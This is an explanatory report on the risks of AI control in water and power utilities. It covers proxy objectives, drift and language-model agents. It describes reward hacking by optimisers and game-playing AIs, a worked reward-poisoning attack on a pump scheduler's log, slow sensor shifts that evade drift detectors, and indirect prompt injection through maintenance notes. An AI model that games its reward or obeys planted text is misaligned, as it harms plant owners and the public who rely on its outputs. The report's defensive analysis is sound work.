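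The two views overlap because an attacker has to recognise a plant's control equipment, get access to it and know which change would do harm. The Monterrey case is good evidence that AI can help attackers recognise equipment, but much weaker evidence that it helps them get access, since Claude tried a familiar technique and failed. Booz Allen's models did get access, but mostly through weaknesses that a skilled engineer could also have used.

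There is least evidence on whether AI can work out which change would do harm. Someone who wanted to overdose a town's water with chlorine would need to find the setpoint in the PLC's memory, work out what limits the PLC applies and know how much chlorine the pump can deliver. A model could learn some of this from manuals and the operators' screens, but it might not find out that engineers had deliberately installed a pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose. Moving a robotic arm in a laboratory doesn't require such local knowledge.

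If AI had largely replaced specialists, attackers with no background in control systems should be able to manipulate a process precisely, even at well-defended plants, but there is no public case of this. The many attacks in 2026 on exposed equipment with weak passwords would fit the view that AI mainly speeds up familiar attacks, but they don't confirm it, because attackers could have carried them out without AI. The lack of more sophisticated attacks is only weak evidence that AI can't help with them, because attackers have little reason to try them while easy targets remain.

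For now, the evidence fits the second view better, but small utilities are an important exception. Some may have been safe partly because their equipment was obscure and few attackers could recognise it or bothered to read the manual. AI makes this obscurity much less of an obstacle. The utilities that lose this protection are often the least able to replace it. John Watters, who runs the security company iCounter, told SC Media that a typical midwestern water utility has one IT person for everything from email to the PLCs. That person is unlikely to notice and stop an intruder within 16 minutes. Small utilities therefore depend more on protections that work without anyone reacting, such as strong passwords and float switches.

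## How can an optimiser meet its target and still run the plant badly?

AI can also run a plant badly with no attacker involved. An optimiser picks the action with the best score, so it can harm something the owners care about if the score leaves that out.

An optimiser needs no intentions and no understanding of water or electricity, even though people describe it as "goal-seeking". A pump scheduler can work by arithmetic alone, adding up the electricity cost of a thousand schedules and picking the cheapest. A reinforcement-learning controller likewise maximises whatever reward its designers wrote, as Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) note in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*.

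The score is usually a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that the system optimises in place of what its owners want. A water utility wants a safe, reliable supply at a reasonable cost. No meter measures that, so the utility might have the scheduler minimise its electricity bill instead. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from AI research, link this problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Reinforcement learning researchers call the resulting behaviour reward hacking. A reward is open to hacking if optimising it can make the true outcome worse, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that most practical rewards are open to hacking to some degree.

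### What a pump scheduler can leave out

*The Pump Scheduling Problem* (Donâncio, Vercouter and Roclawski, 2022) describes a real water network whose operators have several aims besides a low electricity bill. Four pumps fill two tanks, which are 10 metres deep when full. Operators fill the tanks before demand peaks, then let the level fall during the day so that fresh water replaces old. They keep at least 3 metres of water in reserve for emergencies, and generally start each pump no more than once a day.

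A scheduler scored only on electricity cost would give up any amount of these aims for the smallest saving. Using water already in a tank costs nothing, so the cheapest schedule for a single day uses up the fire reserve and leaves the tank nearly empty at midnight. If the electricity price changes every quarter of an hour, switching pumps on and off to follow it saves a little money but wears out the motors. If one tank costs more to refill than another, the scheduler may hardly draw on it, and the water inside goes stale. An average can also hide unfairness between districts. Pressures of 4 bar in a valley and 2 bar on a hill meet an average target of 3 bar, though people on the hill have weak showers.

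Designers can add a missing aim if they can put a price on it. For example, *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Control in Microgrids* (2025) describes a battery controller whose reward includes the cost of wearing out the battery as well as the money made or spent on electricity.

Pump wear is harder to represent in a reward. The reward that Donâncio and colleagues wrote penalises a low tank and gives a bonus for letting the level drop below 6 metres, which encourages fresh water to replace old. It also subtracts the logarithm of the number of minutes the chosen pump has already run that day. To discourage switching, the formula adds 30 to that number when the scheduler returns to a pump it used earlier. But adding 30 to a large number barely changes its logarithm, so the extra penalty is about 1.3 points for a pump that has run for 10 minutes and only about 0.1 for one that has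 run for five hours. A scheduler could therefore switch well-used pumps on and off with almost no extra penalty. This is a calculation from the formula, not observed behaviour.

The researchers say a reward is difficult to specify because it has to balance goals that may conflict, and they don't assume that their formula produces the best schedules. The formula has no term for fairness between districts.

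### A worked example: the tank reserve

Suppose a scheduler has to

minimise energy cost + *p* × (hours that the tank is below its reserve)

where *p* is a penalty in dollars. Letting the tank stay below its reserve for an hour saves some electricity, because the pumps can wait for a cheaper hour.

| Saving from an hour below reserve | Penalty | Effect on the total score | What the scheduler does |
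|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $30 | $10 lower | Breaches the reserve |
| $40 | $60 | $20 higher | Keeps the reserve |
| $90 | $60 | $30 lower | Breaches the reserve again |

At first the penalty for breaching the reserve is too small, so engineers double it and the breaches stop. Then a spike in the electricity price raises the saving from a breach to $90, and the breaches start again. Nobody has changed the objective in between, and the software has no fault. The optimiser breaches the reserve whenever doing so saves more than the penalty. The price spike might come during a heatwave, when people use more water and fires are more likely.

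This penalty also doesn't depend on how far the level falls. An hour at 2.9 metres costs the same $60 as an hour with an empty tank, so once a breach is worthwhile, the optimiser gains nothing by keeping it small. Some researchers have chosen this kind of step penalty deliberately. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks* (2023) compared it with penalties that grew with the size of the breach, and found that it worked best when the only aim was to keep tanks within their limits. When the researchers added energy costs to the reward, they adjusted the weights to keep tank limits the higher priority.

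*Data-driven Predictive Energy Optimization in a Wastewater Pumping Station* (2019) makes the penalty for letting the wastewater level leave a band of 3 to 7.2 metres much larger than the reward for keeping it inside. The larger penalty raises the saving needed to justify a breach, but a large enough saving can still justify one.

### A simulated house where the best score meant no heating

*Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) measured the same effect in a detailed simulation of a Brussels house with an electric heat pump. The controllers had to minimise energy use plus discomfort multiplied by a weight. Discomfort was measured in kelvin-hours, where one kelvin-hour is one degree outside the comfort band for an hour. The researchers tried twelve weights between 0.02 and 2.

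At the lowest weights for comfort, the optimiser scored best by not heating the house at all. Over a two-week test, the house averaged about 7 degrees too cold (2,390 kelvin-hours in total). Increasing the weight fixed this. Most of the change in energy use came between weights of about 0.05 and 0.4, so a weight set slightly too low could give a very different result.

Designers often find these weights by trial and error. A review of 79 studies of reinforcement learning for heating and cooling, cited by Liebeskind and colleagues, found 68 reward designs with weights chosen that way. A weight that works in one building may fail in another. *Building2Building* (2026) says that finding one set of weights for the same trade-off across thousands of buildings is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible, unless designers first rescale the terms for each building.

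### What a hard constraint fixes

With a hard constraint, the scheduler rejects every schedule that takes the tank below its reserve and picks the cheapest of the rest, so no electricity price can make a breach worthwhile. A large enough penalty has the same effect. In the tank example, any penalty above $90 would have prevented the last breach. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) gives the general result that a penalty leads to the same solution as the hard limit once it is at least as large as the most that relaxing the limit could save. But that saving is hard to calculate in advance, as *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015) points out. For the tank, somebody would have to guess the worst price spike that could happen.

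Sometimes no schedule can satisfy a hard constraint. If a main bursts, the tank may fall below its reserve whatever the pumps do, and a program that rejects every schedule that breaks the constraint will return nothing. Control engineers therefore often use soft constraints, which penalise violations instead of forbidding them, according to *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013).

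The Brussels house had the same problem, because it could start a test outside the comfort band and had no cooling. Liebeskind and colleagues therefore built their "hard" controllers with very large weights. They compared learned controllers with model predictive control, a conventional method that uses a model of the building to plan the next 24 hours and replans every 15 minutes. The table shows some of their results, with standard deviations over five training runs given after the ± sign.

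| Controller | Energy, kWh per square metre | Discomfort, kelvin-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feedback controller | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| Predictive control, weight of 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| Predictive control, "hard" limit | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| Learned controller, weight of 2 | 2.11 ± 0.03 | 13.1 ± 5.9 |
| Learned controller, "hard" limit | 2.81 ± 0.03 | 7.5 ± 3.3 |

The "hard" limits reduced discomfort but didn't eliminate it, and they increased energy use. The learned controller's limit applied only to the average discomfort expected over the training conditions, so it didn't guarantee comfort at any particular moment.

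Constraints also protect only what engineers thought to list. In their cooling trials, Luo and colleagues found that building managers could easily tell whether a situation broke a limit, but struggled to list every limit in advance. Some combinations of limits left the AI with no permitted action, and some limits were so tight that the old control rules broke them too. The researchers had considered penalties, but found it very hard to get anyone to say how large each should be.

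The remaining savings are often right at the edge of the limits. In the cooling trials, the AI held the water at exactly its maximum temperature. The cheapest schedule for the tank might similarly hold the level at exactly 3 metres for hours, which leaves no margin if the sensor reads too high. The limit on the level also does not protect the pumps, so the optimiser may switch them more often to save more.

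Designers can also take a requirement out of the reward and enforce it separately. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a simulated ventilation controller whose reward depended only on keeping a room at 22°C. Nothing in the reward concerned fresh air, so separate logic overrode any action that would have pushed carbon dioxide above 1,000 parts per million. This protects the air whatever the controller learns, provided the carbon dioxide sensor is right. (The same approach can hold an AI controller within other safe limits.)

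### Where researchers have found reward exploitation

The clearest cases come from video games. Dharna and colleagues retell one from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which an AI was rewarded for its score. It found a lagoon where the boat could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat kept catching fire and never finished the race, but the AI scored about 20 percent more on average than human players.

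AI players trained on the video game StarCraft II were rewarded for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that grew back. The players learned to let the shields recover so that they could damage them again. Similarly, a pump scheduler that earned points each time it refilled a tank above its reserve level could score well by repeatedly letting the level fall and then refilling the tank. After researchers removed the shield exploit, the AI players learned to break the simulator, so fixing one loophole doesn't rule out another.

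In power-grid simulations, the published examples are mostly poorly designed rewards and warnings. *Curriculum Based Reinforcement Learning of Grid Topology Controllers to Prevent Thermal Cascading* (2021) trained a controller to reroute power on a small test grid. The reward was +1 or −1, depending on whether the last action had caused a failure. After 5,000 practice runs, the controller still couldn't keep the grid running for more than 50 steps, partly because the reward didn't reflect how close each line was to overloading. The controller had never learned the task, so it hadn't exploited a loophole. According to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a common alternative is to reward spare capacity on each line and heavily penalise a grid failure.

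A badly chosen penalty could even make a blackout the best-scoring result. If a controller loses 1 point at every step, 100 steps remain, and a blackout ends the run with a loss of only 10 points, the controller scores best by crashing the grid immediately. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) warns of this risk and avoids it with a reward that is positive at most steps and never extremely negative. It doesn't report a controller that crashed a grid this way.

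Liebeskind and colleagues' unheated house is the best-measured example in heating and cooling. A reward can also hide a problem from the people who check the results. *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026) describes a simulated building whose comfort score is perfect whenever nobody is there, whatever the temperature. The trained controller had no comfort violations, but that figure doesn't reflect the temperature at night, when the building is empty. A controller can sensibly ignore comfort in an empty building as long as the pipes stay warm enough not to freeze.

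*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) collects similar cases from other simulations. In one, a diabetic patient's insulin controller minimised the cost of insulin and hospital visits, but not the risk to the patient's health. In a toy watering task, the software could earn its reward by making tomatoes look watered while they stayed dry. The equivalent at a waterworks would be adding chlorine next to the probe, which would give a good reading while the rest of the water had too little.

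There is no known public account of a learned controller exploiting its reward at a working water, power, heating or cooling plant. This absence is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because few learned controllers run real plants and companies have little reason to publish their failures. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite a review in which only 11 percent of studies of reinforcement learning for buildings had tested it in a real building.

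### The control engineer's reply

A control engineer could fairly say that none of this is new, because a conventional optimiser given the same tank objective would breach the reserve at the same prices. In the Brussels house, conventional predictive control also left the heating off when the weight was too low. At the highest of the twelve weights, energy use differed by at most 2 percent between the conventional and learned controllers, while switching to a hard limit raised it by 7 to 33 percent. How engineers wrote the objective therefore mattered more than whether the controller was learned.

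Engineers have long managed this problem with constraints and with commissioning tests, which try out a controller before anyone relies on it. For the tank scheduler, they could run it on last summer's prices, then multiply those prices by ten and check whether the reserve holds. They could also simulate a burst main or a failed pump. Luo and colleagues regularly compared their AI's choices with those of the old control rules, and several times found that a constraint was blocking actions that were routine under the old rules.

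These tests catch only the failures that engineers think to test for. The scheduler with a $60 penalty would pass if they reran last summer's prices without multiplying them and the highest saving was $55, but it would fail when the saving reached $90. A controller's behaviour can also drift after installation, partly because conditions can change. Conventional optimisers have the same problems, so the reply is still a good argument against treating proxy objectives as unique to AI.

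### What changes when the controller is learned

An engineer can tell from the conventional tank scheduler's objective that it will breach the reserve when the saving exceeds $60. A neural network trained on the same objective only approximates the best schedule, so it might breach the reserve to save $50 or keep it when breaching would save $70. Its behaviour is especially uncertain at prices absent from its training data.

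Training can also produce different controllers from the same reward. In the Brussels house, at a weight of 2, the discomfort under the learned controller had a standard deviation of almost half its average across training runs. The results of predictive control varied only slightly from run to run. (The learned controllers also had less information about the building, which may explain some of the extra discomfort they caused.) An engineer who tests one trained controller therefore can't assume that a retrained one will behave the same way, even with the same reward.

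An engineer can still read the reward, but not the rule that the controller learned from it. Each decision by a learned controller in the house took about 73,000 multiplications, and an engineer can't point to the one that determines when to let a room get cold. A learned controller is also harder to repair. If a conventional scheduler starts its pumps too often, an engineer can find the missing term and add it. With a learned controller, the engineer has to change the reward, retrain the controller and repeat the tests.

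Some designs keep part of the controller readable. In the cooling trials, neural networks made the predictions, but the limits were an explicit list. Luo and colleagues chose this approach partly because a network that picked the settings itself would have needed careful tuning to balance energy use against the limits. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) proposes using reinforcement learning in chemical plants to adjust an operating recipe that people can read.

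*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends recording the system's performance on its real task separately from its reward, whatever the design. For the pump scheduler, that would mean tracking the lowest tank level, the number of pump starts, the age of the water and the pressure in each district. If the energy bill falls while one of these gets worse, the utility can see what it is giving up for the saving.

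## What makes a controller's behaviour drift after it is installed?

A controller that passes its commissioning tests can still run the plant badly a year later, even if nobody has edited its software. One form of this is model drift, in which a model loses accuracy because the plant or its surroundings no longer resemble the training data. Objective drift is a broader term for a growing gap between what a system in effect optimises for and what its owners want, usually while the written objective stays the same. It has four main causes.

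| Cause | Written objective | Learned behaviour | Why it no longer suits the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant or weather leaves the range of the training data | Same | Same | Conditions have changed |
| The system retrains on data its own actions produced | Same | Different | It has learned its own mistakes |
| Someone tampers with rewards or training records | Same on paper, but false rewards can override it | Different after the next training | It has learned what the attacker wanted |
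| Automatic systems react to one another | Same | Same | Their combined effect is harmful |

### When the weather or the customers change

Suppose a waterworks fits a dosing model to a year of clear river water. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Cloudiness, which plants measure in units called NTU, stayed between 1 and 10 that year, and the right dose of coagulant in milligrams per litre was close to

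dose = 10 + 2 × cloudiness

Then a storm raises the cloudiness to 200. The formula gives a dose of 410, but a laboratory test shows that 70 is enough, because the dose needed rises less steeply in very muddy water. A random forest trained on the same records would underdose. It averages doses from those records, so it can't recommend more than 30, the highest among them, and too many fine particles would reach the filters. A limit of 100 in the PLC would reduce the formula's dose from 410 to 100, but it wouldn't block the forest's dose of 30, which is within the normal range.

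Neither model has changed, but both now fit the river less well. K-water's dosing software has a separate category for heavy rainfall, but that helps only if its one to three years of records include a storm as bad as the next one. CISA and its partners point out that changes inside the plant can have the same effect. For example, a new coagulant or a rebuilt pump can make old records misleading.

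The lockdowns of 2020 were a large, unplanned test of this kind of drift. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) studied the type of model that their employer, the power company EDF, uses as its main forecasting tool. They trained it on demand from 2012 to August 2019. Its average error rose from 1.39 percent before the lockdown to 4.83 percent in the first month, and was still 3.12 percent over the next seven weeks. The model kept predicting too much demand because, with shops and offices closed, every day's pattern had started to look like a Saturday's. EDF's experts had to correct the forecasts by hand.

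The researchers then tried models that adapted to new data. The best single model used a Kalman filter, which adjusts its estimates after each new observation. Its error was 2.73 percent in the first month and 1.62 percent afterwards. But the researchers had told the software when the lockdown began, so that it would adapt faster from that date. Without that information, the error in the first month was 3.66 percent. All these errors are somewhat lower than they would be in practice, because the models used actual temperatures instead of weather forecasts.

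Another version adjusted its forecasts of French demand using the changes already seen in Italy, which had locked down a week earlier. On the first two days, its typical error was 1,984 megawatts, compared with 3,005 for the standard model. But Italian demand recovered sooner than French demand, and from mid-April the version using Italian data had an error of 6.09 percent, nearly twice that of the unadapted model.

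Elsewhere the evidence is mixed. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) compared published forecasts on randomly chosen days in April 2019 and April 2020. California's forecasts were 1.28 percent too high in 2019 and 5.39 percent too high in 2020. Germany's went from 3.51 percent too low to 2.49 percent too high, a smaller error in the opposite direction. *The COVID-19 pandemic's impact on U.S. electricity demand and supply* (2020) found larger errors in Florida and New York after the lockdowns began, but a smaller mean error in California than in 2019, which had been an unusually bad year there. A mean error can also be small because large errors in opposite directions cancel out. The lockdowns clearly made some forecasts less accurate, but not all, and operators would have had to measure their own forecast errors to know how large the effect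 was.

### When a system learns from its own actions

Retraining a controller to suit changed conditions can itself cause drift. Once the controller runs the plant, the historian fills up with the results of the controller's own actions. If the model wrongly predicts that a low dose will fail, the controller never applies one, so no new record corrects the mistake.

An advisory system can have the same problem. Suppose a dosing model learns to imitate the doses that operators choose, and the utility retrains it every month. Operators notice when a dose is too low, because the water turns cloudy, and they raise it. They rarely notice when a dose is slightly too high, because the water looks fine. The recorded doses therefore average, say, 1 percent above the model's recommendations. The next model learns to recommend these higher doses, and operators again correct only the low ones. After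 12 rounds the dose is about 13 percent higher (1.01¹² ≈ 1.13), though the river and the model's written objective are the same and nobody decided to use more chemicals. (These numbers are invented too.)

Engineers can break this loop by collecting some data that the model didn't choose. Luo and colleagues had the controller in their cooling trials try settings with less certain effects in 5 percent of its steps. A waterworks would be right to avoid such experiments on drinking water, but its staff can test several doses on samples in the laboratory and add the results to the training data.

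No one appears to have published a measurement of this effect at a working utility. The closest research concerns attack detectors. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, explain that engineers often retrain these detectors on recent plant data, because normal drift can make an old one useless. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) assumes that the retraining uses only data that raised no alert. This is a sensible way to keep attacks out, but it also means that the detector's past alerts determine its future training data. If a harmless storm sets off an alert, its records never enter the training data, so the next storm sets off another alert.

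### When someone tampers with the reward

*Data Poisoning* (2024), a review of attacks on power-grid software, notes that the terms "data poisoning" and "false data injection" overlap. But "poisoning" usually refers to attacks on machine learning. In reward poisoning, the attacker changes the scores a reinforcement-learning controller learns from.

Suppose a pump scheduler's reward is the negative of the day's electricity cost. Pumping at night costs $40, so it earns −40, while pumping in the evening earns −70. An attacker who wants the pumps to run in the evening, when the grid is busiest, gets access to the reward log and changes each −40 to −80, leaving the evening rewards unchanged. After retraining on the altered log, the scheduler pumps in the evening because −70 is a higher reward than −80.

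From then on the attacker needs to do little. The scheduler pumps at night only when it is experimenting, so nearly all the new records are genuine, and an auditor who checked a recent sample would probably find nothing wrong. The formula in the design document is also unchanged. But the altered records imply a cost of $80 for days when the utility paid $40, so comparing the full reward log with the electricity bills would expose the attack.

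Some controllers are much harder to poison than others. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, worked out when a cheap attack is possible, meaning one where the average change per practice run shrinks towards zero as training continues. They assume that the reward for an action is

*r* = φ · θ

where φ is a list of numbers describing the situation and the action, and θ is a list of weights. (They also assume that the way the situation changes has a similar linear form.) The attacker looks for false weights that leave the reward for every desired action unchanged, but make that action better in the long run than every alternative by some margin ε. The false weights also have to stay within a size limit. If the largest possible ε is above zero, a cheap attack exists. If it isn't, the attacker has to keep making large changes, even against a standard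 learner with no special defences. For instance, if φ didn't distinguish night from evening, no weights could make the evening look better. A scheduler that couldn't tell night from evening would be safe from this attack, though it would also be useless for saving money.

The researchers tested their prediction in simulations of balancing a pendulum, driving a car up a hill and making a two-legged robot run. In each, an attacker tried to force a chosen behaviour, such as making the robot run backwards. The attack succeeded 97 to 100 percent of the time in cases the theory classed as vulnerable, and failed 88 to 93 percent of the time in cases it classed as robust. But the same task could fall into either class, depending on how the software had learned to describe it, so an engineer couldn't use the test to certify a plant as safe.

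Each simulated learner had up to 20,000 practice runs. A pump scheduler that learned from one real day at a time would take about 55 years to complete that many, so a utility would train it mostly in a simulator. This makes the simulator a more realistic target for this attack than the live plant, particularly if a vendor runs it.

Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *When Critics Disagree*, tested how few rewards an attacker needs to change to make a learning controller perform worse. Their controller ran a simulated radio link, setting the transmitter's power and the angles of a reflecting panel to maximise the data rate. It used two neural networks, called critics, to estimate how good each action was. The attacker lowered the reward in half of the steps where the critics disagreed more than they had in three-quarters of recent steps, or about one step in eight overall. Over ten runs, this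 reduced the data rate more than an attack that lowered the reward every second step. The researchers plotted the reduction but didn't give a percentage.

A radio link is very different from a waterworks, and this attacker could read the critics' outputs during training. Someone with that much access to a utility's training software could probably do damage in a simpler way, such as by replacing the finished model. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says that research on the security of reinforcement learning is still limited in general. There is no known public case of reward poisoning at a utility.

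An attacker who tampers with training records instead of rewards leaves the objective unchanged. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* tested this on 11 detectors with data from the SWaT treatment plant, at contamination levels of 1 to 10 percent. Mixing attack records in with the normal ones did the most harm, especially to detectors that classify a reading by its closeness to earlier readings, because a few mislabelled attacks are enough to give the next attack close neighbours. Adding random noise to normal records did much less harm, but the noise was small, so the result doesn't show that corrupted readings are safe. Some simpler detectors withstood contamination better than the neural networks.

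### When automatic systems react to one another

Controllers can also cause trouble together when each is working as its designers intended. The best-documented recent case is in *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. That case did not involve AI control.

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a high-voltage line in the eastern United States. Such lines reconnect automatically after a fault, in case the cause has gone. This one made three attempts at each end, but the fault was permanent, causing six short circuits in 82 seconds. Protective equipment correctly cleared each one within 66 milliseconds, but the local voltage briefly dropped to between 25 and 40 percent of normal each time.

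Many data centres nearby used a rule that counts voltage dips. Typically, after three dips within a minute, the site switches to backup power and stays on it until someone reconnects it by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and stayed off for hours. In total the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts, all of it data-centre load that the customers' own equipment had disconnected. The drop in demand raised frequency and voltage. The effects were mild, and operators lowered the voltage by switching off equipment that normally supports it.

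Some of those data centres may have been running AI models, but fixed rules triggered the disconnections. No rule had drifted, and each site's equipment protected its computers as intended. The harm occurred because many sites followed the same rule at once and nobody had checked that rule against the way power lines reconnect.

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, when PJM lost about 3,800 megawatts of data-centre load after a single line failed in Northern Virginia. According to preliminary findings, a first group of data centres took 2,970 megawatts off the grid, which raised the voltage and caused a second group to disconnect another 1,099 megawatts. These figures add up to more than the total, perhaps because some load had already returned. PJM reported no significant effect on reliability and brought supply and demand back within its balancing limits in nine minutes.

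Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that no individual setting was wrong, and that the sites disconnected together because companies had copied the same designs from site to site. His employer owns data centres, so he has an interest in saying that nobody was careless, but NERC's account supports his explanation of how the sites came to disconnect together.

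The same thing could happen with AI. In a hypothetical case, 500 water utilities buy the same pump scheduler, and each moves 2 megawatts of pumping to the cheapest hour. Demand in that hour jumps by 1,000 megawatts. This might push up the price, and the next day all 500 schedulers might move the pumping to a different hour. A test of one scheduler at one utility would find no fault, so engineers would have to simulate many copies responding to the same price.

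### Freezing, retraining and going back to the old controller

The simplest defence is to freeze the model, so that it stops learning once installed. This prevents it from being trained on its own mistakes or on records that an attacker changes later. But freezing doesn't help when conditions change or when the model interacts with other systems. The standard French forecasting model was frozen in this sense, and its error stayed high for weeks while adaptive versions improved.

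CISA and its partners recommend continually updating models with new plant data and testing them in simulation before deployment. Staged retraining does both. Engineers first test the new version away from the plant, on records that include past storms and equipment failures. They then run it alongside the current version, without letting it control anything, and compare the two. If the new version does well, they give it control of one pump or one treatment line before the rest.

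Knowing when to retrain can be hard. Months after the first lockdowns, it was still unclear which new habits would last, such as working from home or getting up later, according to *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* (2021). The lockdowns had also disturbed the yearly pattern in the records used to train later models. If a utility retrains too early, its model may learn a temporary change as if it were permanent, but if it waits, it keeps using a bad model. Obst and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in every adaptive method between reacting quickly to a change and staying steady when nothing has changed.

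Two main kinds of drift test can help with the timing. One compares current conditions with the training data. It would flag the storm immediately, because a cloudiness of 200 is far above the training maximum of 10. It might have missed the lockdown, because the dates and temperatures in March 2020 were ordinary. The other measures the model's errors and would have caught the lockdown within days, but this requires the right answer for comparison. A power company learns the true demand soon after each forecast, whereas a waterworks doesn't know what the ideal dose would have been unless someone tests a sample.

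A drift test is useful only if failing it triggers a response. CISA tells owners to set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems when performance or safety falls too low. For example, the plant could switch from the dosing model to the old controller whenever cloudiness goes above 10, or when the dose indicated by laboratory tests differs from the model's by more than 20 percent two days running. Engineers have to check that the old controller can cope with the same conditions, since a simple dosing rule may also fail in a storm.

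Automatic handovers can also cause problems. The data centres' rule for switching to a backup after a set number of dips caused harm because so many sites reached that number together. If many utilities used the same AI with the same threshold, one regional storm or bad data feed could switch them all to their backups at once. Vendors could reduce this risk by varying the thresholds and staggering the return to AI control.

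### Why slow changes are the hardest to catch

A slow change is harder to detect than a sudden one because it gradually becomes part of the recent data used for comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a film builds up on a chlorine probe, making it under-read by a further 0.01 milligrams per litre each week. The controller adds more chlorine to compensate, so the screen still shows 1.0. A detector raises an alarm if the reading differs by more than 0.1 from the level predicted from the pump speed and flow. Engineers retrain the detector on the latest data every four weeks.

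Just before each retraining, the detector measures a difference of about 4 × 0.01, or 0.04, which is too small to trigger an alarm. Retraining then makes the new relationship normal, and the difference starts again from zero, so it never gets near 0.1. After a year, though, the probe reads 0.52 too low, and the water contains 1.52 milligrams of chlorine per litre instead of 1.0. If the engineers had never retrained the detector, it would have raised an alarm in the eleventh week.

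An attacker can imitate gradual drift. *Learn to Adapt* (2022) describes an attacker who takes over a few sensors and shifts their readings so slowly that neither the attack detector nor the drift test reacts. The system then records the false readings as normal and learns from them. Lowering the alarm threshold would catch slower changes, but ordinary noise would then set off more false alarms, which busy operators might start to ignore.

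A better defence is to compare each new version with the one originally approved, as well as with the one before it. In the dosing example, each monthly model differs from the last by only 1 percent, but after 12 retrainings the model differs from the original by 13 percent. Adding up small deviations over time, as CUSUM does, can also reveal gradual drift, provided nobody resets the total at every retraining. However, plants change over the years, so comparison with a fixed reference will eventually raise an alarm even when nothing is wrong. Someone then has to test a water sample to find out whether the river or the probe has changed.

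## Do AI agents built on language models add a different risk?

A pump scheduler or a dosing model can do harm only through the few outputs its designers gave it. A scheduler with a bad objective may drain a tank, but it can't email a contractor or rewrite a PLC's program. An AI agent built on a language model chooses its own steps, can do whatever its tools allow, and reads text as well as sensor data. This adds two risks. Somebody can steer the agent by planting text that it will read, and the agent can go beyond its task even without an attacker.

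### How an agent works through a task

Suppose a low-chlorine alarm goes off at night and the operator asks an agent to find out why. The developer has connected the agent's language model to several tools, programs it can call by writing a request in a set format. One searches the historian, another opens manuals and maintenance notes, and another creates work orders. The model starts with the developer's instructions, the operator's question and a list of the tools. It might first request the last six hours of chlorine readings. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next request. This repeats until the model gives an answer or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

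Engineers can list everything a simple scheduler might do. For example, four pumps that are each either on or off have 16 combinations in any hour. An agent that has ten tools and takes eight steps could use them in 100 million different sequences, even before counting the values it puts in each request, so nobody can test more than a tiny fraction. The risk depends heavily on what the tools can do, and most of those sequences are harmless if the tools can only read data.

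Even read-only tools can leak information through the requests an agent sends. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) examines this kind of leak. An agent that can search the web might, for example, include details of the plant in its search terms.

### What vendors offer, and what can write to equipment

Many of the language-model products that vendors sell for control systems are assistants for engineers or operators. Siemens' Industrial Copilot, for example, drafts PLC code from a description in ordinary language, and an engineer checks the code before loading it. Such an assistant doesn't command equipment, but if the engineer misses an error in its code, the PLC will repeat that error many times a second.

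CISA and its partners expect vendors to sell "intelligent devices" whose AI can engineer and modify control. Researchers have already connected language models to industrial equipment. *PLCBench* (2026) tests whether agents with access to real PLCs can cause lasting physical effects, so it is technically possible for an agent to write to a controller. It is unclear whether any utility allows a language-model agent to do so in a live plant. K-water's closed-loop AI uses more conventional models.

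A buyer needs to know which tools an agent can call and whose account it uses. An agent that works through an operator's login can do anything the operator can, and the logs won't show which of them made a change. CISA therefore recommends giving the AI its own identity in the logs. An agent may also have tasks waiting to run, so a stop command has to cancel those too, as Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* argues.

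### A maintenance note that becomes an order

A technician services a pumping station and writes in the log, "Filter replaced. Please close this job and order two more." The note is for a clerk, who does both. On Friday a manager asks an AI assistant to summarise the week's notes. The assistant writes the summary but also orders another two filters, so the utility gets four.

The assistant was supposed to summarise the text but treated it as an instruction, and no attacker was involved. Planting such text deliberately is called prompt injection. The attack is direct if the attacker types the text into the assistant, and indirect if the text arrives in something the assistant reads, such as an email, a web page or a maintenance note.

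The model receives its instructions and the notes together as text. Developers can mark which parts to trust, but current models don't reliably follow those marks. Modbus has a similar weakness, because its commands don't identify the sender. Filtering out anything that resembles an order wouldn't help much, since maintenance logs are full of legitimate orders between staff.

Planted text can influence which tool an agent chooses, what values it sends and how it interprets the results, even when the agent uses only permitted tools. For example, a false note that a second chlorine probe is broken might lead the agent to ignore the one reading that would have revealed a fault.

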